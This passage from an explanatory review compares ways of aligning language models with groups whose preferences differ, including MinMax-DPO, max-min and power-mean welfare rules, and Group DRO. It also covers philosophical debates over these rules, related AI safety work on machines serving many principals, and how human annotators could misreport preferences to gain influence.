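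The methods above compare losses on data. Chidambaram and colleagues instead compare what groups get from a policy. Their example has two users and three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 for user 1 and 0, 10 and 1 for user 2. Max-min picks the third response, because user 1's 0.02 is the highest minimum. Compared with the second response, this raises user 1's reward by only 0.01 and lowers user 2's by 9. Minimax regret picks the second response, because it leaves neither user more than 0.01 below their best possible reward.

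They call their method MinMax-DPO. It doesn't need a reward model, because each group's own DPO policy already contains its rewards:

1. Find hidden groups among the annotators with expectation-maximization, and train a DPO policy $\pi_k$ for each group $k$.
2. Generate responses with every policy, and measure how much each group values them. For group $k$ and responses from policy $j$, calculate

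$$L_{k,j} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_j}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

   By the DPO identity, this is the group's average reward divided by the KL weight, apart from the undetermined constant.

3. Calculate the regrets $R_{k,j} = L_{k,k} - L_{k,j}$, in which the constant cancels.
4. Choose weights $w_j$, adding up to 1, that make the largest of the groups' regrets $\sum_j w_j R_{k,j}$ as small as possible.
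5. For each response, draw one of the policies with probability $w_j$ and let it answer.

The fourth step is a zero-sum game in which one player weights the policies and the other weights the groups. Both use exponential updates like those in Group DRO, but each update uses twice the latest payoffs minus the previous ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for Group DRO. The table of regrets is small, so this step takes little compute once the group policies exist.

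In the 80/20 example with a KL weight of 1, each group's regret is zero under its own policy and 1.76 under the other group's. With equal weights, both groups have a regret of 0.88 and the combined policy produces response A half the time. Adding a constant to either group's rewards doesn't change these results.

A regret can also be negative. DPO trains each group's policy with a KL penalty, but the regret leaves the penalty out, so another policy may earn a group more reward than the group's own policy does. The method counts negative regrets as zero.

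*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) lists both MinMax-DPO and Group Robust Preference Optimization as remedies for the neglect of minorities. The two methods can still protect different groups, because a group whose members disagree with each other may have the highest loss but very little regret.

#### Results

For the version published in 2026, Chidambaram and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on two sets of simulated annotators. In the first, 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with answers drawn in proportion to their country's survey percentages. In the second, users with one of three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The researchers used four hidden groups for each dataset. They seem to have tested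 a variant that trains one new policy instead of mixing the old ones. The table gives each hidden group's regret.

| Data | Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Minimax regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| | Equal mixture of group policies | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 |
| | Pooled DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Personalities | Minimax regret | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 |
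| | Equal mixture of group policies | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 |
| | Pooled DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 |

Compared with pooled DPO, the method reduced the highest regret by 46% on the surveys and 17% on the personalities, where group 4 ended up slightly worse off. The equal mixture was a weak baseline, since pooled DPO matched or beat it for every group.

Chidambaram and colleagues say that only Mexico had any regret left on the surveys. But the columns are hidden groups, and the personality data have four of them for only three personalities, so a column needn't correspond to a country. The test also scores the method by the same quantity the method minimizes, and doesn't measure whether real or simulated Mexicans would prefer the new policy's answers.

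The benchmarks can also be inaccurate. For one of the two opposed personalities, the best hidden-group policy ranked only 58% of test pairs correctly, compared with 76% for a policy trained with the true labels. On the surveys, pooled DPO was more accurate for Indonesia and Mexico than any of the hidden-group policies. When the benchmark is poor, regret measures distance from a poor estimate of what the group wants. A small group could therefore look well served only because there was little data to train its policy.

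### What regret leaves unsolved

Regret removes the constant from each group's rewards, but not their scale. In a Bradley-Terry model, the scale depends on how consistently people choose. If people's welfare is $v$ and their choices have noise of size $s$, the model recovers $v/s$. Aouad and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, assume that $s$ is the same for all users.

Suppose instead that group B's members are three times as erratic in their choices as group A's, perhaps because they read the responses in a second language. Group B's welfare gaps are then three times as large as its fitted rewards imply. In the two-policy example, group B's regret under policy 1 is 1.2 instead of 0.4, while group A's regret under policy 2 is still 0.8. Minimax regret should therefore have picked policy 2, but the comparisons would look the same.

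A developer can compensate for the unknown reward scale of a single population by adjusting the KL weight, but one KL weight can't correct several groups' scales at once. The developer could rescale every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but that assumes the groups have the same amount at stake. User 1, who is nearly indifferent, would then have a regret of 0.5 from the second response, up from 0.01.

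A policy's regret also depends on which other policies are available. If we add a third policy to the example that gives group A 0 and group B 3, group B's best reward becomes 3, and the highest regrets are 2 under policy 1, 1.6 under policy 2 and 2 under policy 3. Minimax regret now selects policy 2 instead of policy 1, although both groups' rewards from those two policies are unchanged. D'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem therefore doesn't apply to regret, because it requires the ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities from those two. A group can thus gain influence if its best available policy is very good for it, however bad that policy is for others.

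The best result available to each group also depends on the reference model, because the KL penalty limits how far the group's own policy can move from it. Suppose that in the 80/20 example the reference model already produces response A 90% of the time, and the KL weight is 1. Max-min training with centred rewards reduces this to 50%. If the developer instead measures each group's gain over the reference model, max-min training leaves it at 90%, since any change makes one group worse off. Minimax regret, with the KL penalty included, gives about 85%. Even the minority's own policy would produce response B only half the time, so the minority's regret is measured against that policy rather than one that always produces B.

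## What protecting the worst-off costs the others, and the rules between average and worst case

Raising the lowest group's result usually lowers someone else's. Suppose a developer could accurately measure the welfare of three equally large groups on a common scale from 0 to 1. An uneven policy gives the groups 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and an even policy gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages are 0.7 and about 0.57, so a developer who maximizes the average picks the uneven policy. One who uses max-min picks the even policy, which gives the third group 0.2 more and each of the others 0.3 less.

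### The case against max-min

The economist John Harsanyi attacked Rawls's use of max-min in a 1975 article. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Max-min favours the cancer patient, who is worse off either way, but Harsanyi thought most people would treat the otherwise healthy one. He objected more generally that max-min puts the smallest interest of the worst-off person above the greatest interests of everyone else.

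The same thing can happen in training. If the even policy gave the groups 0.4, 0.4 and 0.31, max-min would still choose it over a policy that gave them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, although the third group would gain only 0.01 and the others would lose 0.5 each. Max-min ignores group size, so it would make the same choice even if the third group were tiny.

A group that no policy can satisfy causes a related problem. Suppose the third group's welfare can't rise above 0.35, perhaps because it wants something the model can't do. It then stays worst off under any policy that serves the other groups tolerably, and their welfare doesn't affect the objective until it falls to the third group's level. Measuring regret instead of welfare helps, because this group's best possible result is also low. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their worst-group objective may be too conservative and may reduce average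 performance.

Harsanyi also argued for adding up utilities, using a 1955 theorem that Aouad and colleagues cite to justify doing so in RLHF. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that society's preferences also satisfy them and treat everyone symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of utilities.

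Max-min violates one of these axioms. If one policy gives two groups 1 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 1, max-min ranks the policies equally, because the lowest result is 0 either way. The axioms imply that a coin flip between two equally good options is as good as each of them. But the coin flip gives each group an expected 0.5, so max-min ranks it above both policies. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin flip is fairer, and that society's preferences therefore needn't satisfy this axiom. MaxMin-RLHF's even split in the 80/20 example makes sense only if he was right.

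### Scope, ties and extra weight

Rawls's main reply, in 1974, was that he did not mean max-min for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found it odd that a basic moral principle should stop applying below a certain scale.

This defence doesn't help developers much, because it restricts the principle to society's basic structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over what that structure includes. Some philosophers count only legally coercive institutions, which leaves out private companies. Others judge an institution by how profoundly it affects people, and by that test a model that millions consult about their health or legal rights might qualify, though one that writes film reviews presumably would not.

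If two policies are equally good for the worst-off group, a refinement called leximin compares them for the next worst-off, and so on. This rules out levelling down, because results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 rank above 0.3 for everyone. But leximin still favours taking 0.5 from each of the two better-off groups to give the worst-off group 0.01 more.

One can also give the worst-off extra weight without giving them absolute priority. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the priority view. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a benefit to worse-off people. This seems to me the most promising answer to Harsanyi's examples, but someone has to decide how much extra weight to give.

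### From the average to the minimum

A family of averages called power means turns that decision into a single number. Xiong and Singh use it in this form, where $u_i$ is group $i$'s welfare and the weights $a_i$ add up to 1:

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_i a_i\, u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. With equal weights, the geometric mean ranks policies by the product of the groups' welfare, known as the Nash product. As $p$ falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest group's welfare. The table applies this mean to the two policies, with equal weights.

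| $p$ | Rule | Uneven policy (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) | Even policy (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | **0.70** | 0.57 |
| 0 | Nash product | **0.62** | 0.56 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.54 | **0.56** |
| −5 | | 0.37 | **0.55** |
| −∞ | Max-min | 0.30 | **0.50** |

The choice of policy changes at $p \approx -0.72$. Under the uneven policy, a small gain for the group at 0.3 counts $3^{1-p}$ times as much as the same gain for a group at 0.9. The factor is 3 under the Nash product, 9 at $p = -1$, and 729 at $p = -5$.

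These numbers depend on where the welfare scale starts. Adding 1 to every figure gives the uneven policy the higher harmonic mean, 1.65 to 1.57. Comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point, so a developer can't interpret $p$ without first fixing one. Xiong and Singh fix it by assuming that some base policy has the same known average reward on every objective. With groups in place of objectives, this means assuming that the base policy serves every group equally well.

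The Nash product can avoid this problem. John Nash proposed it in 1950 for bargaining problems, measuring each side's utility relative to what it would get if the talks failed. A developer could likewise measure each group's gain over the reference model and rank policies by the product of those gains. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the undetermined constant that affects max-min cancels when the gains are computed. The scale that affects regret also stops mattering, because multiplying one group's rewards by 3 multiplies every policy's product by 3 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if two groups want exact opposites, the developer would be left with the reference model, as with max-min applied to the same gains.

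Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, trained a language model on a reward of this type, the geometric mean of the user's welfare and the model's. The reward is zero if either side's welfare is zero, and it increases more when the worse-off side gains than when the other side gains the same amount. The model's "welfare" is a weighted sum of answer quality, brevity and the quality of its reasoning about the interaction. The work shows that reinforcement learning can use such a reward, but because one side is the model, it doesn't test a conflict between groups of people.

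### Putting a limit on the worst group's influence

Ramesh and colleagues propose a simpler compromise. They mix the average loss with the worst group's loss, using a trade-off parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1 and fixed group weights $\mu_g$:

$$(1-\chi) \sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

In the three-group example, the same mixture of average and minimum welfare favours the even policy once $\chi$ exceeds 0.4. The parameter also limits how far one group can dominate an update, because a group's total weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g$ plus at most $\chi$. With five equally weighted groups and a $\chi$ of 0.5, every group keeps at least 10% of the weight and no group gets more than 60%, even one whose loss can't be reduced.

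One can work out the effect exactly in the 80/20 example, with a single prediction for both groups and $\mu_g$ equal to their population shares:

| $\chi$ | Predicted preference for A | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.375 or more | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

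The average loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so small departures from that minimum raise it only slightly. Raising $\chi$ from 0 to 0.2 cuts the minority's loss by 0.34 and adds 0.04 to the average. Raising it further to 0.375 cuts the minority's loss by another 0.21 but adds 0.08 to the average. Raising $\chi$ beyond 0.375 has no further effect.

The weights matter as much as $\chi$. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the weights could be equal for all groups, but in this example that would give a prediction of 0.50 at every value of $\chi$, including 0. They leave open how to tune $\chi$ for a given application.

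### Combining rewards before or after averaging

Park, Liu and Kong (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a related family to combine the reward models of $N$ people or groups:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\Big(\frac{1}{N} \sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

This formula equals the average when $\alpha$ is 0 and approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ falls. In the three-group example, the choice changes at an $\alpha$ of about −3.2. Unlike a power mean, the formula works with negative rewards. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't affect the ranking, but adding a constant to only one group's rewards can.

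*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Zhong and colleagues, uses power means. As Xiong and Singh describe it, the method learns a reward function for each group, combines them into one reward and trains a policy on it. The developer has to retrain the policy whenever $p$ changes.

MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' average rewards, which can lead to a different policy from combining the groups' rewards for each response. Suppose response A is worth 1 to one group and 0 to another, response B is worth 0 and 1, and response C is worth 0.4 to both. If the developer takes the minimum for each response, A and B score 0 and C scores 0.4, so the policy learns to produce C. If the developer takes the minimum of the groups' averages, producing A and B equally often gives both groups 0.5, which beats C. Taking the minimum for each response therefore favours answers that nobody dislikes, even when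 alternating between other answers would serve both groups better on average.

In Xiong and Singh's method, the developer chooses a required level $c$, and the target set contains every combination of the groups' average rewards whose power mean is at least $c$. Training then moves the policy's results toward the nearest point in the set. For max-min with $c = 0.5$, the nearest point to the uneven policy's results is (0.9, 0.9, 0.5), so the next round trains for the third group alone. With a finite $p$, every group keeps some weight.

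They prove that setting $c$ close to the highest achievable minimum recovers MaxMin-RLHF. A lower $c$ would work as a floor. With $c = 0.3$, the uneven policy already meets the requirement, so the method need not take anything from the other two groups. That would answer Harsanyi's objection differently, by guaranteeing each group a minimum without trying to raise that minimum further.

### Giving the worst-off more labels

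Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply power functions earlier, when the developer collects data. An AI model can predict people's preferences cheaply but gets some people wrong more often than others, and the developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons. The method measures how accurately the current labels represent each person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of another label is then roughly

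$$\text{expected error removed} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s current accuracy, $w_i$ is a fixed priority, $\varepsilon$ is a small shift and $\rho$ plays the role of $p$. With the paper's settings of $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a label for someone at 0.7 counts 2.5 times as much as an equally informative label for someone at 0.9. As $\rho$ falls, the allocation eventually becomes the max-min one, provided that there is only one such allocation.

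They trained policies on four collections of synthetic preferences, with true labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI-generated labels for the rest. Although the method prioritized poorly represented people and a randomly chosen tenth of the population, it closed 75–86% of the gap in average predictive performance between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone.

This is encouraging, but the conflict between people is milder here than in policy training. Someone who doesn't get a label keeps the AI's guess about their preferences, and making one person's labels more accurate doesn't make another person's less accurate.

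### What happened when researchers compared the rules

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared several rules on the same task in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained Gemma-2B to answer questions from the survey collection that Ramesh and colleagues used, treating each country as a group. In one task, the model ranked four answers by their popularity with "a typical group". The prompt didn't name a country, so the model had to give one ranking for all of them.

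A small model for each country calculated a reward for each ranking, and a central server combined these rewards by taking their average, minimum or maximum. A fourth, adaptive rule gave more weight to countries with low past rewards. The researchers trained with three rewards: rank correlation, a position score and exact match. The position score gives credit for each answer in the right place, with the most credit for the top place. The table shows every trained model's position score, both averaged across countries and for the worst-served country.

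| Rule | Trained on rank correlation: average | Worst | Trained on position score: average | Worst | Trained on exact match: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Minimum | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Maximum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Adaptive | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Before this training, the model scored 0.50 on average and 0.41 for the worst-served country. Taking the minimum, which was meant to protect that country, gave the lowest average with each of the three rewards. It never gave the best result for the worst-served country, and with two of the rewards it gave that country the worst result of any rule.

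One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the minimum for each answer depends on a single country's predicted reward, so an error in that prediction directly affects training. The table has no error bars, and most differences between the worst-country results are 0.01 to 0.03, so the order of the rules could easily change in another run. Srewa and colleagues note that there may be relatively little conflict between groups in these survey data.

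The paper recommends the adaptive rule partly because its text reports a worst-country score of 0.61 for that rule. In the paper's table, 0.61 is the average score, and the worst-country score is 0.45, below the 0.47 from simple averaging. The adaptive rule also switches to the plain average whenever the countries' rewards are similar enough, and the paper's index shows that they were similar enough at the end of this run. The adaptive rule and simple averaging may therefore have been identical for part of the training.

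### When every group has the same bias

If every group prefers one policy to another, max-min and every power mean with positive weights also rank that policy higher. So no choice of $p$ can correct a bias that all the annotators share.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this with BA-DPO, which adds a bias term for a named attribute to the DPO loss. If an answer won partly because annotators favoured that attribute, the policy learns less from the win. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators in three classes of 20. All three classes favoured women's names. Two favoured names associated with Black people, and the third leaned against them. Group DRO used the true classes as its groups, while MinMax-DPO had to infer its groups.

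The table shows how often each trained model signed with the favoured names, in percent.

| Method | Women's names, 0.5B model | Black-associated names, 0.5B model | Women's names, 8B model | Black-associated names, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.8 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 96.4 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 98.6 |
| Group DRO | 92.7 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 90.4 |
| MinMax-DPO | 92.3 | 70.2 | – | – |
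| BA-DPO | 54.9 | 60.8 | 49.2 | 55.5 |

Group DRO and MinMax-DPO barely reduced the preference for women's names, on which the classes agreed. Both did somewhat better on race, where one class disagreed, as expected of methods that respond to disagreement. MinMax-DPO's result on race is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 16 points either way. The method also put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators in a single hidden group.

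The real annotators shared a bias toward longer answers. DPO increased the small model's average answer length from 289 tokens to 385. Group DRO, with each annotator treated as a group, increased it to 390, and BA-DPO increased it to 341.

Ferrara and colleagues' results show that protecting a minority of annotators with Group DRO or MinMax-DPO doesn't protect people harmed by something all the annotators like. BA-DPO can help those people, but only if the developer names the relevant attribute in advance. The results don't count against Group DRO or MinMax-DPO as ways of protecting a minority of annotators, because Ferrara and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods and measured bias rather than how well each class was served.

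### Who should choose the rule

Xiong and Singh suggest that developers could learn $p$ from preference data. Flanigan and Si (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone may want a model to treat groups equally across all its answers, but they can't express that by choosing between two answers to one prompt, because whether an answer makes the treatment more equal depends on the model's other answers. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from such comparisons, however many a developer collects.

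Another approach is to ask people about the rule directly. Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 2,508 participants chose principles for an AI system. Participants who didn't know their own position chose to prioritize the worst-off more often than those who did, and were more likely to endorse that choice on reflection.

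Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment to defend the average. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should maximize expected utility, which here is the average. He could explain a preference for helping the worst-off as caution about ending up among them. But Weidinger and colleagues found that concern for fairness accounted for the difference, rather than attitudes to risk or political views. Their result supports giving the worst-off some priority, but it doesn't show whether that priority should be absolute or which value of $p$ a developer should use.

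*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that developers who pool their annotators' choices are already using an aggregation rule, and it lists MaxMin-RLHF among the methods that make the rule more explicit. It adds that some links between such methods and social choice theory are still at the preprint stage and are not settled practice. The preference-training experiments described here used research models of at most about eight billion parameters, and none trained a deployed assistant on a worst-group objective.

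## What the methods owe to AI safety work on serving many people

Before 2018, some AI safety researchers were asking how one machine should act for several people who want different things. They call each person a principal. Their recommended rules differ from those used in MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization, and they also studied problems that neither method addresses, such as people misreporting their preferences to gain influence.

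### One machine, several principals

Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, consider a machine that makes a series of decisions for people who differ both in what they want and in what they expect to happen. They look for Pareto optimal policies. When the principals share the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem tells the machine to maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Desai and colleagues prove that fixed weights aren't enough when beliefs differ. After each observation $o$, the machine has to multiply each principal's weight by the probability $P_i(o)$ which that principal gave it:

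$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, P_i(o)}{\sum_j w_j\, P_j(o)}$$

Suppose two farmers share a robot and start with equal weights. One thinks each day has an 80% chance of rain, and the other thinks 20%. After one rainy day the first farmer has 80% of the weight, and after three rainy days in a row she has 98%. Both can accept this in advance because each expects their own forecast to be more accurate, and so expects to hold 68% of the weight on average after the first day.

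The principals have to negotiate the starting weights, because the rule doesn't determine them. The rule also doesn't protect the worst-off, since a farmer who predicts badly soon has almost no say. Group DRO does nearly the opposite. With a loss of $-\ln p$ and a step size of 1, it divides a group's weight by $p$, the probability the model gave to that group's choices, so groups that the model predicts badly gain weight. The two probabilities measure different things, but the contrast makes it unlikely that one rule came from the other.

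*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Critch and David Krueger, is a research agenda about preventing AI from causing human extinction, and it doesn't propose an algorithm. It classifies problems by whether one or many people delegate to one or many AI systems. In each case, people have to understand the systems, instruct them and keep control of them. Critch and Krueger had a strategic reason to care about many people sharing one system, because companies or countries that can't agree on how to share it may race to build their own.

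In an assistance game, a machine tries to help a person and learns what that person wants by watching what they do. When it helps several people, one of them may act misleadingly so that the machine later favours them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Arnaud Fickinger, Critch, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, shows that people will act honestly if they have to earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work.

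Suppose a person works for ten days before the machine takes over, and she loses 1 point a day by pretending to have different preferences. If the pretence gains her 0.2 points a day afterwards, she comes out ahead only if the machine works for more than 50 days. This deterrent to pretending depends on people living with their own choices while the machine observes them, whereas a paid annotator loses nothing by choosing a response she dislikes. The machine in this model maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards, not the lowest reward.

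In a post later that year, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch rated how much existing fields would help to prevent extinction. He gave machine learning fairness 6 out of 10 and computational social choice 7, but robustness to unfamiliar data and preference learning only 1 each. He reasoned that companies would work on robustness and preference learning anyway, because their products need both, whereas fairness research got engineers to think about how a system should serve many people at once and about the demands that governments might make. The two 2024 methods combine all four fields, except that Ramesh and colleagues don't use social choice theory. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of whole fields, so they are little guide to the value of any particular method.

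### Closer precedents

RLHF came partly from safety research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short video clips. They fitted a single reward function with the Bradley-Terry formula and assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. The model could only treat disagreement between annotators as error, which did little harm when the goal was to get a simulated robot to do a backflip.

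Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so developers should look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. He discussed three ways to find them: identifying principles that different traditions already share, asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and using social choice theory to combine people's views. He later worked with Weidinger and colleagues on their veil-of-ignorance experiments.

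Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind came much closer to max-min training in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They asked small groups to write opinions on political and moral questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted statements that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how much each member would like each draft, and a welfare function combined these predictions to pick a draft. The welfare functions they considered ranged from the average to the Rawlsian minimum.

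Bakker and colleagues applied max-min to a language model's output two years before MaxMin-RLHF. They used the rule to choose among finished draft statements for people who were present and whose opinions were in the prompt, whereas MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy to serve groups whose members it can't identify. In the earlier study, people preferred the chosen statements to those of a model that was only prompted in more than 70% of comparisons. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to object to the result.

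In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed the weaknesses of RLHF and divided them into problems that better RLHF might solve and fundamental ones that it can't. One fundamental problem is that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. They warned that current methods treat differences between annotators as noise, which favors the majority and may disadvantage under-represented groups. The two 2024 papers try to solve almost exactly this problem.

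### What the two papers cite

The table compares the reference lists of the revised MaxMin-RLHF paper and the May 2024 preprint of Group Robust Preference Optimization.

| Earlier work | MaxMin-RLHF | Group Robust Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Sen on social choice | Yes | No |
| Studies of disagreement among annotators | Yes | No |
| Oren, Sagawa and other work on DRO | No | Yes |
| Fairness criteria | No | No |
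| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | No | Yes |
| Gabriel (2020) | No | No |
| Bakker and colleagues (2022) | Yes | No |
| Casper and colleagues (2023) | Yes | Yes |
| The 2018 and 2020 safety works on many principals | No | No |

The conference version of MaxMin-RLHF has the same gaps. The published version of Group Robust Preference Optimization again traces its approach to robust training through pretraining research and Group DRO.

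Ramesh and colleagues credit the DRO papers they drew on. They adapted their convergence proof from a 2009 paper on stochastic optimization by Arkadi Nemirovski and colleagues, which they also cite for their weight updates. They cite MaxMin-RLHF too, so their work wasn't independent of it. They also mention an earlier example from Anthropic, where Yuntao Bai and colleagues (2022) weighted a reward model's losses on two kinds of data, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The "groups" there were goals for the model rather than groups of people.

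In their abstract, Chakraborty and colleagues say their method is connected to DRO, but the revised paper's reference list contains no work on DRO. They cite a review by Casper and colleagues for the point that most methods consider only the average preference. Ramesh and colleagues cite the same review, but as an overview of RLHF and for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what people want.

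### Descent, shared ancestry or coincidence

The 2024 methods share none of the mathematics in the work on many principals. Desai and colleagues shift weight toward people whose predictions come true, and Fickinger and colleagues maximize a sum. Neither paper recommends maximizing the lowest reward. This difference seems to be better evidence than the missing citations that the 2024 methods didn't come directly from that work.

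Missing citations are weak evidence because researchers leave out work for many reasons, including limited space and not knowing that another field has studied the same problem. Chakraborty and colleagues don't cite Christiano and colleagues (2017), although their method builds on that work. They instead credit RLHF to Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem*, perhaps because they confused the similar surnames. Their reference list also contains the same paper on summarization three times, so it isn't a careful record of what influenced them.

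Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who had each co-written one of the 2020 works on many principals, also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues, so their earlier work may have reached the 2024 papers indirectly. A similar link connects fairness research to the DRO papers by Oren and Sagawa, since Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang co-wrote both those papers and the 2018 paper on users who leave. But Ramesh and colleagues took an algorithm from the DRO papers and at most a statement of the problem from the review.

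Even the problem these methods address came partly from outside AI safety. Chakraborty and colleagues quote crowdsourcing research by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who in 2015 called the idea of one true answer a myth. Annotation researchers had reached that view without any concern about dangerous AI.

A common origin in RLHF therefore explains the setting better than direct borrowing from this safety work does. Both methods start from RLHF, which safety researchers helped to develop, and both papers cite a safety review that describes their problem. The solution, optimizing for the worst-off group, seems to have come from elsewhere. Sen's book and the DRO papers already contained this rule, and it is an obvious alternative to optimizing the average once a developer has a separate reward or loss for each group. An earlier paper by Bakker and colleagues also contained it. Chakraborty and colleagues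 cite that paper for learning several reward functions and for drawing attention to diverse preferences, but they credit the rule to Sen.

Neither paper cites the earlier work on many principals or compares its method with it. The omission matters because those earlier researchers had already asked questions that the two papers leave open.

### Annotators who misreport

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned rules for making collective decisions, An and Du (2026) list strategic manipulation among the open problems. For auctions, they define a bidder's incentive to lie as the most that the bidder could gain by reporting something false while everyone else's reports stay the same:

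$$\max_{\hat v_i} \; u_i(\hat v_i, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i})$$

Here $v_i$ is bidder $i$'s true valuation, $\hat v_i$ is a false one, $v_{-i}$ are the other bidders' reports, and $u_i$ is the bidder's true benefit from the result. If the formula's value is zero for every bidder in every situation, the rule is strategyproof. The formula applies equally to a group of annotators.

In a simple example with two groups and two responses, the majority prefers response A by a reward gap of 2, so its members choose A 88% of the time, and the minority prefers B by the same amount. If both groups answer honestly, the max-min policy produces each response half the time, ignoring the KL penalty. But the minority could agree to misreport how strongly it prefers B. The developer has to choose a zero point for each group's rewards, and that choice determines which misreport helps the minority. The table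 shows how often the policy produces B when the minority misreports.

| Response or level that counts as zero | Minority chooses B 73% of the time | 88% (honest) | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's least favourite response | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| The midpoint between the two responses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each group's favourite response | 33% | 50% | 67% |

If each group's least favourite response is assigned a reward of zero, the minority gains by seeming hard to please. When its members answer less consistently, the reward model assigns them a low reward even for B, and the policy produces B more often to compensate. Their true average reward rises from 1 to 1.33, while the majority's falls to 0.67. If each group's favourite response is assigned zero instead, max-min becomes minimax regret, and the minority gains by exaggerating its preferences.

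The midpoint looks safe only because there are just two responses. Suppose there is a third response, C, which both groups actually value at −2, while A and B are worth 2 and 0 to the majority and 0 and 2 to the minority. Each group's three rewards average zero, so the developer has nothing to correct, and if both groups report honestly, the policy still splits evenly between A and B. But if the minority claims that C is worth 1, its average rises to 1. Centring then lowers its apparent rewards from A and B by 1 each, and the policy produces B 75% of the time. The lie doesn't hurt the minority, because the policy never produces C.

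A few annotators could do this if the clustering step put them in their own cluster, which seems plausible if they answer alike and differently from everyone else. If 100 people each make the same number of comparisons, five who coordinate can change a pooled preference probability by at most 5 percentage points. With their own cluster, those five have as much say in max-min training as the other 95.

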